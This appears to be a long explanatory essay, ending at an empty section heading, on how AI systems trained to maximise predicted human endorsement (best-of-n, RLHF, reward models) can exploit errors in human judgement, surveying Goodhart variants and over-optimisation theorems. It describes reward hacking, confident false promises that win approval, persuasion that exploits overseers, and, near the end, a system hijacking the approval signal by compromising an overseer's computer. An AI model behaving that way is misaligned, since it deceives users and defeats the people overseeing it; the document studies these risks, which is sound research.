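# Maximising Predicted Human Endorsement: Why an AI Built This Way Can Exploit Errors in Human Judgement

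## What it means to maximise predicted human endorsement

An AI system maximises predicted human endorsement when it estimates how favourably people would judge each possible output and gives the one with the highest estimate. Endorsement is a favourable judgement that a person gives when asked, such as a high rating, a thumbs-up, an approval, or a preference for one answer over another. The design suits tasks that no formula can score, such as writing a good summary or giving sound advice, unlike chess, where a program can count its wins. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Most people can tell whether the egg came out well, but hardly anyone could write that judgement as a function of the robot's sensor readings.

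The release of ChatGPT made the method widely known, as Lambert (2025) recounts in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The method is attractive because what people endorse is usually better than what they reject. But a thorough search for whatever people endorse will also find outputs that they endorse by mistake.

### The design in three steps

The first step is to collect human judgements. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers gathered several summaries of each Reddit post in a set and asked paid evaluators to pick the better of two. In 2017, Christiano and Leike's team had done the same with simulated robots and Atari games, asking contractors to choose between two short clips of the system's behaviour. Both groups asked for comparisons instead of marks out of ten, and the 2017 team reported that people found comparisons easier to give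 in some of the tasks.

The second step is to fit a predictor, a separate model that estimates what the judge would say. (Most machine-learning papers call it a reward model.) The usual method assigns each output a number r, and assumes that the gap between two numbers fixes the odds of the judge's choice:

P(judge prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

A gap of 1 means the judge should pick A about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Fitting the predictor means adjusting the numbers until these odds match the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the judge answers at random one time in ten, because people make mistakes even when one option is far better.

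Developers use a predictor because training can involve thousands of hours of behaviour, and paying people to watch all of it would be too expensive. In the 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", people judged less than 1% of the system's behaviour and a predictor filled in the rest. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way from about an hour of human feedback.

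The third step is to search many candidate outputs for the one with the highest predicted endorsement. A system that does this is a maximiser, and developers build two main kinds.

The simpler form is best-of-n. A language model drafts n answers to the same question, the predictor scores each draft, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The model itself is not changed. Some papers, among them *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), call this rejection sampling, but Lambert reserves that name for a variant in which developers then train the model on the highest-scoring drafts. In an early success, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used the language model GPT-3 to answer questions with the help of a text-based web browser. The best system first learned to imitate human demonstrators, then used a predictor to choose among its answers. Judges preferred the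 chosen answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted answer on Reddit 69% of the time. Both figures count endorsements, so they show that the search found answers judges like, but not whether those answers were better in other respects. According to Lambert, companies often use related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of their chatbots, which use extra computation on each reply.

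The other form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which changes the model. The model writes an answer, the predictor scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds, the model produces in a single draft the sort of answer that the predictor would previously have picked from several. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI's researchers used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into a system that follows written instructions. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models to imitate worked examples, and reward them for passing checks, such as getting the correct final answer in mathematics. A reward for passing a check does not depend on anyone's endorsement, so the weakness described above applies to the RLHF stage in particular.

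### Measuring how hard the search pushes

Best-of-10,000 is the same procedure as best-of-4 but selects far more strongly. Researchers therefore need a measure of optimisation pressure, meaning how far selection has moved the outputs from what the model gave before. They usually use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer sampled from the new system, they calculate how many times more likely the new system is to give it than the old one was, then average the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero if the two systems behave identically, and large if the new system often gives answers that the old one almost never gave. People loosely call this a KL "distance", though swapping the old and new systems gives a different number.

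For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a bound that appears in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). The bound is about 0.6 for four drafts, 1.8 for sixteen and 5.9 for a thousand. Pressure by this measure rises slowly, since each further unit takes nearly three times as many drafts. The true value can fall well short of the bound. If a model gives its top-scoring answer one time in ten, adding drafts can at most make that answer certain, so the divergence levels off at log 10, or about 2.3. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the bound with exact values and reports levelling-off of this kind.

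RLHF has no n to cap the pressure, so developers add a brake. They subtract a penalty from the predicted score:

training score = predicted endorsement − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

The constant λ sets how heavily drift is penalised. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes the penalty's purpose as keeping the model near its starting point and preventing it from over-optimising the predictor. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert calls this penalty the most popular control of its kind, and adds that reinforcement learning typically moves a model much further, in KL terms, than best-of-n does. KL divergence measures how far the answers have moved but not in which direction, so it could be the same whether a model has moved towards accuracy or flattery. To tell these apart, experimenters plot an independent measure of quality against the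 divergence.

### Three places where the chain can break

Suppose a woman with a painful knee asks an assistant which treatment to try. The assistant drafts many answers and gives her the one with the highest predicted endorsement. That answer is the best one for her only if three conditions hold, each of which can fail separately: the prediction matches her verdict, her verdict matches what she would think on reflection, and her reflective view is right.

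The predictor can score an answer highly even when the person whose judgement it predicts would not. In the ratings used to fit the predictor, answers that mentioned clinical trials may have done well, because careful answers tend to mention trials. The predictor could then give its highest score to an answer full of trial names with almost no advice. The woman would dislike this answer at a glance. This is not a failure of human judgement, since no person endorsed the answer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a case from an Atari game, in which researchers froze a fitted predictor and trained a new system against it. The predicted score climbed while the real game score collapsed. Fresh human judgements during training help with this kind of failure, as Christiano and colleagues found, because people see the strange new behaviour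 and mark it down.

Even if the predictor matches her verdicts perfectly, the top answer might confidently and sympathetically recommend an injection and promise that she will be walking comfortably by the weekend. She reads it on her phone and approves. Given an hour, the leaflet and a talk with a pharmacist, she would have learned that the injection is dangerous alongside a drug she already takes, and she would have refused it. Her quick verdict differs from her considered endorsement, which is the judgement she would reach with more time, information and help.

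This method usually learns from quick judgements. In the 2017 experiments, contractors took three to five seconds over an average comparison, which is probably long enough to judge a clip of a simulated robot but far too short to judge a prescription safely. Leike and colleagues list three kinds of work that people cannot easily evaluate unaided: highly technical material such as machine code, very complex systems such as a corporate network, and actions with delayed effects, such as putting a new gene into an ecosystem. Medical treatment is to some degree technical, complex and delayed in its effects. Collecting more hasty ratings would not help, because the predictor would only learn to predict hasty judgements more accurately. Nakano's team tried to make judging easier by requiring the system to collect references for its answers. Paul Christiano proposed aiming directly at considered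 judgement, with approval-directed agents that take the action an overseer would rate highest after thinking it over.

Finally, suppose that the woman does take the hour, reads everything and still chooses the injection. It may nonetheless be bad for her, perhaps because the published trials were too short to reveal damage to the joint that appears after ten years. Her judgement would then be reasonable but wrong. Whether such errors are always possible depends on what one means by "good". The essay *Why Agent Foundations?* treats a thing as actually good if the person would still think so with more complete information and understanding. On that definition, enough information would rule out the error, though a person with only an hour and the existing literature could still make it. On some other views, even a well-informed person can be mistaken about her own good.

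The judge is often a paid contractor, not the patient. Lambert points out that RLHF relies on the assumption that ratings collected from such workers in a controlled setting reflect what later users want. A contractor could think carefully about the knee, endorse the injection for patients in general, and still be wrong about this patient.

These failures need different remedies, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others. An experiment that replaces the human judge with a large model can show that a predictor is faulty, but not how a hurried person's judgement differs from a careful person's. Later sections therefore state which failure each study measures.

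### Goodhart's law and its four variants

This family of failures is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he wrote, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The common version is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy used for it to collapse. Here the goal is a good output and the proxy is predicted endorsement. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms.

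- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect measure also chooses for the measure's errors. The top-scoring answer about the knee is probably a good one, and probably also one that the judge or the predictor overrates.
- Extremal: the measure tracked the goal over ordinary cases, and selection moves into territory where it no longer does. People who judge everyday medical advice well may judge badly when they meet an answer unlike any they have seen.
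- Causal: someone raises the measure by a route that does not raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) offers the example of length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a predictor may come to reward length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better.
- Adversarial: an agent with goals of its own manipulates the measure. A model that could anticipate its judge's blind spots could write answers to fit them.

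The regressional effect is the mildest and the hardest to escape. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the score equals true quality plus random noise, so an output with a very high score can be expected to be worse than its score suggests but still better than average. The other mechanisms can do real damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation does not advance the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur.

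*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of reasoning systems, suggests that the mechanisms tend to appear in order as optimisation grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. If so, a trial under weak optimisation gives little assurance about strong optimisation, because the worst mechanisms may not have started to operate. The adversarial kind is the least settled of the four. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set it aside because the models in its 2022 experiments were judged too weak to manipulate a predictor, and warned that its results might not hold for models that could. *Embedded Agency* adds that this can happen without anyone intending to manipulate the judge, because a large enough space of possible outputs will contain some that have the same effect as deliberate manipulation.

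Endorsement can be reliable on ordinary outputs and unreliable on outputs selected for being endorsed. Suppose a judge is right about 999 answers in every thousand and gives the remaining one, a corner case, a higher mark than any sound answer receives. An auditor who checked the judge on a hundred ordinary answers would have about a 90% chance of finding no mistake. A best-of-n system with a perfect predictor of this judge would deliver a corner case whenever its drafts contained one, which happens about 1% of the time with ten drafts, 63% with a thousand and over 99% with five thousand. The judge's competence does not change with the number of drafts, and the auditor's report is accurate. *Embedded Agency* argues that human judgement would not deserve trust on proposals that someone had heavily optimised to look good to it, and that a system that reproduced human judgement perfectly would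 have the same problem.

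## Mathematical results on choosing the highest predicted score

When a system always picks the output with the highest score, the result can be anything from a mild disappointment to unlimited harm. Mathematicians have worked out a good deal about which to expect. Most of their models start from one equation:

score = quality + error

The score is the predicted endorsement, quality is how good the output actually is, and the error is the difference between the two. The equation has a single error term for mistakes by the predictor and mistakes by the judge, so most of the theorems apply to both.

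### Noise and corner cases

Suppose that quality and error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of the variation in scores then comes from quality and half from error, so a draft with a score of 4 has an average quality of 2. The highest score among 1,000 drafts averages about 4.6, of which only about 2.3 is quality. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this gap between score and quality the optimizer's curse in 2006. Even when a judge's errors average zero over all the drafts, the winner's error is positive on average, because a favourable error makes a draft more likely to win.

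The chosen draft is worse than its score predicts, but still better than average. An average draft has quality 0, so selecting by the noisy scores adds 2.3, compared with 3.2 for a perfect judge. With 10,000 drafts, the gain from the noisy scores rises to 2.7. Someone who knew how noisy the scores were could halve them all to get unbiased estimates of quality, but the same draft would still rank first.

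A formula in Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, covers normal distributions more generally. Write V for the variance of quality, E for the variance of the error, and C for the covariance between them, which is negative if the judge tends to overrate bad outputs. Then

share of a very high score that is quality = (V + C) / (V + E + 2C)

Selection improves quality less when judges are noisier. If errors spread three times as widely as quality and are unrelated to it, the share is one tenth, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts has a quality of only about 1.0. Majka and El-Mhamdi state the result for cases where quality varies more than error, which guarantees a positive share. Without that condition, the share can be negative, but only if V + C is negative. Scores and quality are then negatively correlated among ordinary drafts too, which a developer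 could notice in a fairly small sample. So when quality and error are normally distributed, a score that helps on ordinary outputs keeps helping however hard a system selects.

This result depends on the normal distribution, which makes the relationship between score and quality a straight line that continues indefinitely. Human judgements might look roughly normal around the middle, where many small influences add up. But the line is not guaranteed to continue to the highest scores, which are the ones a maximiser selects.

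The previous section's judge rates one bad answer in every thousand above all the sound ones, so best-of-n returns one of these corner cases with probability 1 − 0.999^n. Suppose that the quality of sound answers is again normally distributed, that the judge perceives it exactly, and that a corner case has a quality of −10. The table gives the average quality of the chosen answer for this judge and for the noisy one, which produce different patterns.

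| Drafts | Noisy judge | Judge with corner cases | Chance of returning a corner case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | −5.1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | −10.0 | almost 100% |

With ten drafts, the second judge is better than the noisy one. Its results peak at about 1.7, with around 35 drafts, and then collapse. If it gives each corner case a score of 6, its scores have a correlation of about 0.88 with quality across unselected answers, compared with 0.71 for the noisy judge. A developer who compared the judges by these correlations would therefore choose the second, even though it fails when selecting from a large number of drafts.

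The example assumes that the largest error falls on a bad answer, so error and quality are no longer independent. It also assumes that the corner case outscores everything else. If the corner case scored only 2, a system with 1,000 drafts would nearly always find a sound answer that beat it, and more selection would remove the problem. The example can therefore apply even to people who are not easy to fool in general. It requires that they would rate some bad answers above the best good ones, and that the model writes such answers often enough for the search to find them.

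RLHF also favours the answers with the highest predicted scores, but shifts towards them gradually. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes this as exponential tilting. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the KL penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, suppose that before training a model gives an ordinary answer scoring 0 in 89.9% of cases, a good answer scoring 1 in 10%, and a corner case scoring 2 in 0.1%. With λ at 1, the good answer's share rises to 23% and the corner case's to 0.6%. At 0.5 the shares are 44% and 3%, and at 0.25 they are 58% and 32%. At 0.1 the model gives the corner case more than 99% of the time. Gans argues more generally that RLHF raises quality when the learned score tracks it, but can amplify the mismatch when it does not.

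### Light and heavy tails

If errors are independent of quality, the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. The standard normal distribution is light-tailed, with a draw exceeding 4 about once in 30,000 times and exceeding 8 less than once in a thousand trillion. Under a heavy-tailed power law, doubling the threshold might divide the chance by only eight.

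If two strangers' heights add up to 4.2 metres, both are probably very tall, but if their fortunes add up to ten billion dollars, one is probably a billionaire and the other an ordinary person. A predicted score is also a sum, of an output's quality and the error in the prediction. When errors have a light tail, an output with a very high score usually has both high quality and a high error. When errors have a much heavier tail than quality, the output is usually of ordinary quality and its score is high because of one enormous error.

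In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two theorems about a system that accepts only outputs scoring above some threshold. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted outputs rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, average quality eventually falls back to what it would have been with no selection. They call the second result "catastrophic Goodhart". The name somewhat overstates the theorem, since the system loses all the benefit of selection but ends up no worse than it would be without selection.

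El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked through cases on both sides of the dividing line. When quality lies between 0 and 1 and errors follow an exponential distribution, the quality of the selected outputs rises as selection becomes stricter, then levels off. If the errors instead follow a power law, quality rises, drops sharply, and ends at the average for unselected outputs. When quality also follows a power law, the result depends on whether quality or error has the thicker tail. If quality does, the score becomes an almost perfect guide to quality among the top outputs.

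They also derive a rule of thumb for unfavourable distributions. If the score correlates with quality at ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, that limit is roughly the top half, and at 0.99 it is the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The decline is far slower with normally distributed errors, so the rule is a warning for bad cases. Still, best-of-100 already selects the top 1%, and quick human ratings are very unlikely to correlate with quality at 0.99995.

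Kwa and colleagues also have a result about the KL penalty. If scores under the starting model are heavy-tailed, some models achieve an average score as high as one likes while their KL divergence from the starting model is as small as one likes. For example, suppose the starting model exceeds a score of t with probability 1/t³, and a new model behaves in the same way except that one answer in a thousand scores above 10,000. The new model's average score is at least 10 higher, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02. By comparison, choosing the best of four drafts can produce a divergence of up to 0.6. If instead one answer in 100,000 scores above a million, the gain is as large and the divergence is about 0.0003. Average quality hardly changes in either case, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. With normally distributed scores, the first change would produce a divergence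 of about 50,000, so the penalty would rule it out.

This theorem requires only the heavy tail, so error and quality need not be independent. It shows that such models exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that in most training runs both the score and the divergence would grow large instead. They also note that a bounded score prevents the problem.

Human endorsement is bounded, because nobody can give more than ten out of ten or approve with a probability above one. A heavy tail would therefore have to come from the predictor, whose scores have no upper limit. On the scale described in the previous section, a gap of 20 between two answers already implies odds of nearly 500 million to one that the judge would prefer the first. No collection of human ratings could support odds that high. A developer could cap the scores, but that would not fix corner cases.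 In the table above, quality collapses even though no error exceeds 16.

Kwa and colleagues also tested real predictors. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with two open-source models, and 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat with the larger of the two, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores looked light-tailed, although Starling's results on the random strings were ambiguous. Because random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched for high-scoring texts with a method from jailbreaking research. The best text it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and Llama would write it by chance about once in 10^582 attempts. A model trained to produce that text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 and an average score only about 0.02 higher. Within the limits of the search, these results are reassuring about the two predictors, which date from 2024 or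 earlier. They are only indirect evidence about the predictors' errors, because the test measured scores, and they don't show whether the judges behind the ratings were right.

If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, more optimisation should keep improving quality, but in the 2022 experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, quality eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent. In their example, quality is standard normal, and the judge makes normally distributed errors, with a variance of 4, on answers of middling quality (between −1 and 1) and no errors on the rest. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet as the threshold for accepting an answer rises, nearly all the accepted answers are middling ones with a favourable error, because errors of that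 size are much more common than truly outstanding answers. The paper says the average quality of accepted answers approaches 0. The limit seems to be 1 instead, since selection favours the better answers even among the middling ones, but quality stops rising in either case.

Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a worse case, in which the lowest-quality outputs tend to have the largest errors and selection drives quality to its minimum. Here a lighter tail makes quality fall faster, whereas it has the opposite effect when errors are independent of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example where quality falls without limit, even though the judge's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality. An auditor who checked only the average and spread of the errors would find nothing wrong, but extreme errors are slightly more common for worse outputs, and a strong enough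 search finds them.

Of the theorems' assumptions, human endorsement is least likely to meet the one that error is independent of quality. The promise that the woman with the painful knee will be walking comfortably by the weekend makes the answer worse, because it is false, but it also makes her like the answer more. Error and quality are linked whenever a fault makes an answer more appealing. Such faults need not be common, and the theorems don't cover how common they are.

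El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated one such link. A recommender system repeatedly asks a user whether the content should move up or down a scale, but the user's stated preference drifts towards what they have already seen. The developer's measure of satisfaction underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Yet the algorithm that scored highest on the measure had a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best candidate had 56,539. They present this toy model as suggestive, not as evidence about real recommenders. It does show that a measure built from people's answers can correlate strongly with true satisfaction overall even when the option it ranks highest is far worse than the best available.

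### Features that the score ignores

Other theorems leave out random errors and deal with scores that ignore something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of features, each of which people want more of. Resources are limited, so not every feature can be high at once, and each feature has a lowest possible value. A machine maximises a score that depends on only some of the features.

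Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were above that value, the machine could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise a feature that counts towards the score, so the state would not be final.

One example is a content platform with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best possible state has each feature at 5, for a total of 20. If the score counts only revenue and engagement, and no feature can go below zero, the machine ends up raising those two to about 7.1 each and reducing the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. True value rises at first if there are unused resources, then falls once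 the machine starts reducing diversity and well-being to increase revenue and engagement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition under which this becomes arbitrarily bad. They call the condition compactness, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than any chosen level. They prove that compactness holds exactly when maximising any score that omits a feature eventually pushes true value below any chosen level, provided that the minimum value of an omitted feature is low enough.

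The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but thinks that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because the outcome also depends on how low the features can go. Neth gives an example with two features, x and y, in which 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20 and neither feature can go below zero. True value is x + y. A machine that maximises x alone ends with a total of about 4.25. That is a serious loss if both features start at 3, for a total of 6, but a small gain if both start at 2, for a total of 4. Compactness holds in both cases. The condition is also too strong, because it excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can fail even if there is such a limit.

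Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, is the assumption that some omitted feature is now above its floor and that every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Combined with the first theorem, this implies that maximising the score eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Actual Balance is easier to believe than compactness and needs only a ranking of states from better to worse. But it assumes a large part of the conclusion, because the theorem shows that the feature reaches its floor but not that this is worse than the present. Neth acknowledges that the argument also does not establish how long the decline takes.

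Both versions depend on the assumption that the score completely ignores some feature, and that this feature competes for resources with features that count. Human endorsement meets the first condition in some cases. For example, a rating can't reflect joint damage that appears in ten years if nobody can foresee it from the answer. It is less certain that the second condition holds. In a short answer, a warning about drug interactions does compete for space with reassurance, but many hidden features of a text take up no extra space. Citing a real trial takes as many words as citing an invented one, so a judge who cannot tell them apart gives the system no reason either to invent trials or to avoid inventing them. The theorem also assumes that the machine can reach any possible state and keeps going until it can gain nothing more, and choosing the best of sixteen drafts meets neither assumption.

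Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that both harms disappear if the machine holds the omitted features constant, or if people keep revising the score to cover whatever currently matters most and the machine acts slowly enough for them to keep up. Neth replies that this requires people to measure the features they left out because they were hard to measure. Collecting new ratings during RLHF revises the score in this way and has the same limit, since judges cannot mark down a problem they cannot see.

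### The geometry of over-optimisation

The theorems about omitted features describe where a search ends. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the path it takes and why quality often rises before it falls. The paper represents each way a system might behave as a point inside a many-sided solid. Score and quality each correspond to a direction in this space, and training moves the system in the direction of the score.

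Suppose a system can give three answers: A has a score of 0 and a quality of 0, B has a score of 0.9 and a quality of 1, and C has a score of 1 and a quality of 0.3. Every mixture of the answers is a point in a triangle, and each corner means always giving the same answer. If the system starts by giving each answer a third of the time, its average quality is 0.43. Moving in the direction that raises the average score fastest means giving A less often and B and C more often, so average quality rises. When A's probability reaches zero, the system is at the edge of the triangle and its average quality is 0.63. It can then raise the score only by moving along the edge towards C, and quality falls to 0.30 once it always gives C. The system was moving slightly more towards C than B from the start, but quality still rose because it was also giving A less often.

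In general, training changes direction each time it reaches a boundary, and each change takes it further from its starting direction. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the gain in score per step shrinks as training continues. Harm becomes more likely with further optimisation, but is less likely if the directions of score and quality are close.

The same geometry shows when to stop so that quality doesn't fall. If the angle between score and quality is at most θ, and the next step makes an angle φ with the score, the step cannot reduce quality as long as θ + φ is less than 90 degrees. In the triangle, θ is about 48 degrees. The first stretch follows the score exactly, so φ is zero and the step is safe. The slide along the edge makes an angle of about 85 degrees with the score, which brings the sum to about 133 degrees, so a cautious developer would stop on reaching the edge, the best point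 on the path. Karwowski and colleagues derive an early-stopping method that provably avoids the fall in quality, along with bounds on how much potential quality it gives up.

Using such a rule requires knowing the angle θ, or at least an upper limit on it. In an artificial environment, the experimenter chooses the true reward and can calculate θ. Nobody knows θ for human endorsement, and estimating it would require a measure of quality that does not rely on endorsement. The guarantee fails if the estimate is too small, and the rule stops training almost at once if the estimate is very large.

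Karwowski and colleagues also tested how common the fall is. They generated small artificial worlds, such as grids for an agent to cross, with pairs of randomly drawn rewards at varying angles to each other. One, the true reward, stood for quality, and the other stood for the score. Over 30,400 data points, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The effect can therefore arise without special construction, though it was absent in most of these cases. The figure is not an estimate for chatbots, because people's ratings do not differ from quality at random.

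### Low test error is not enough

Developers usually check a predictor by its error on held-out judgements, which are ratings not used to fit it. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) analyse mathematically how much this check guarantees. They compare the test error with regret, the gap between the best achievable performance and that of the system trained on the predictor. If the average test error is low enough, regret must also be low, but a predictor with a low test error can still produce a system with high regret. This happens mainly because optimisation changes the system's outputs, so it no longer gives the answers on which the developers tested the predictor.

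The corner-case example shows how low the average error would have to be to count as "low enough". Suppose a predictor is exact on 999 answers in a thousand and wrong by 16 on the other. Its average error is 0.016, which looks excellent, yet best-of-10,000 almost always returns the answer it is wrong about. If the bad answer were a thousand times rarer, the average error would be a thousand times smaller, but a search over a thousand times as many answers would still find it. To rule this out, the average error must be small compared with the chance that the rarest damaging answer turns up in the test. For long texts, these chances are so small that no test could measure an average error that finely. The high-scoring text that Kwa and colleagues found had a probability of one in 10^582.

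The theorem depends on the assumption that training can reach answers that hardly ever occur in the test data. RLHF plausibly meets this assumption, since its purpose is to make rare answers common. In practice the search is limited and may never reach the worst answers, so the theorem shows only that success isn't guaranteed. It also covers only the predictor's errors, not the judge's.

### Is harm the default?

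Maier, Maier and David (2025) reach a much stronger conclusion in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which more optimisation does harm, is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems. No written or learned objective fully captures what developers want, so some error is inevitable. According to the theorems of El-Mhamdi and his co-authors, the strong form is avoidable only if errors have thinner tails than quality. Maier and colleagues consider this unlikely, because errors can grow along every dimension that the objective leaves unconstrained. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation as a matter of principle, since nobody can tell in advance where it will start to do harm.

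The mathematics does not support so broad a claim, because the theorems cover only particular families of distributions, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge. Nor does having many unconstrained dimensions make tails heavy. The sum of many small independent errors tends towards a normal distribution, which has light tails, so at least one of the dimensions would need a heavy tail of its own.

There is also a problem with treating tail thickness as the main factor in the outcome. In the cases El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through where errors are independent of quality, a thick error tail can make quality decline from its peak, but only to the average it would have without selection. Selection can leave people worse off than no selection only if the errors are linked to quality, and tail thickness is then no longer a reliable guide. In the example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, which Maier and colleagues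 cite, the lighter tail gives the faster collapse. A better case for pessimism would instead argue, with evidence about people, that the outputs they overrate most are bad ones.

Maier and colleagues also say that the tails are unknowable because nobody can write down the true goal. If so, it is hard to see how they could know that harmful tails are likely. The existing evidence does not clearly show that harm is the default. The predictors that Kwa and colleagues tested had light-tailed scores, and true reward declined in about a fifth of the cases that Karwowski and colleagues generated. However, neither result transfers easily to a frontier system trained on human ratings.

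The narrower claim about the turning point holds up better. None of these theorems lets a developer calculate the turning point from the scores alone. Even so, a developer can look for it by increasing the optimisation in stages and asking slower, better-informed judges to assess the results at each stage. Neth similarly suggests stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse. These checks would catch errors that a careful judge can recognise, provided that the stages are small enough for the damage to be reversible, but they would miss any error that careful and hurried judges both make.

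## Theoretical arguments about where human endorsement and quality part

The theorems don't establish whether the outputs that people overrate most are bad. That depends on how people judge, and people can seldom observe quality directly. The woman with the painful knee can't tell from an answer whether the injection will work. She goes by whether the answer is fluent, sounds confident and agrees with what she already thinks, and perhaps by whether a friend walked better after the same treatment. These signs are useful because people who understand a subject usually explain it more clearly than people who don't, and a doctor who is often confidently wrong tends to lose patients.

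### Why good signs stop working

Suppose that half of all ordinary answers are correct, and that 80% of the correct ones sound confident but only 20% of the incorrect ones do. A confident answer is then correct 80% of the time, so a judge has good reason to favour it. A system trained on those judgements may learn to write every answer confidently. Confident answers would then be correct only half the time, because confidence would no longer depend on whether the answer is correct. Judges would notice confidence as well as before, but they would still approve of confident answers as if 80% of them were correct.

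Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, gives an example from early web search in a comment on Richard Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021). Pages that used the word "omelet" often had omelet recipes, so a search engine could rank pages by counting the word. But among all possible pages, those with the highest counts just repeat "omelet". Hardly anyone had a reason to write such pages until search engines ranked them highly, and then spammers began writing them. Yudkowsky compares this to computer security, where a program that never fails on random inputs can still fail against an attacker who looks for an input that breaks it.

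People can misjudge even their own experience. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, Wentworth uses illustrative figures to describe a day at a theme park where queueing takes up 95% of the time but only about 30% of the memories. A system that planned outings to earn high ratings afterwards would put too little weight on shortening the queues. A reader's comment under the dialogue describes a different error, in which people give the answer they feel they ought to give. The commenter expects most people to say there is no limit to the cost they would accept to save a child from leukaemia, although no health service could act on that answer.

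Errors like these are regular, so a predictor can learn them. In the passage that Tyre and Wentworth discuss, Yudkowsky argues that the model that best predicts people's ratings also predicts their mistakes and gives high scores to outputs that cause them.

### Christiano's three routes

*In defense of maximization*, by Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, describes what a search for approval might find. Christiano imagines a system that proposes a sequence of actions. An overseer reviews a small fraction of them in advance, and the rest go ahead without human involvement. The system always picks the action the overseer would approve of most if they reviewed it.

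The system might pick an action because the overseer misunderstands it and expects impossibly good results. This is a particular danger among the actions rated highest, because an action the overseer understands can look only as good as it is, while a misunderstood action has no such limit.

The system might also win approval with an argument that exploits human fallibility. The overseer may fully understand what the system proposes to do but accept it for bad reasons. A dishonest advocate can use anything the listener finds convincing, not only the considerations that really favour the action.

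In a case Christiano calls especially extreme, merely viewing the proposal compromises the overseer's computer and seizes control of the approval signal. The recorded approval is then not a human judgement, even a mistaken one. A maximiser would look for this only if its predictor forecasts what the computer will record rather than what the person will think. A predictor fitted to ratings of ordinary text is unlikely to score a hijacked computer highly, because its training data contain no examples of one, but a system with a detailed model of the whole rating process might do so.

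Exploiting overseers' misunderstandings probably takes the least skill, since a search only has to keep whatever they happen to misread. Manipulating overseers takes some knowledge of people or a great many attempts, and attacking the computer takes knowledge of software. Christiano does not think these problems rule out his proposal, partly because other AI systems could help the overseer spot such tricks.

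### Judgement shaped by ordinary persuasion

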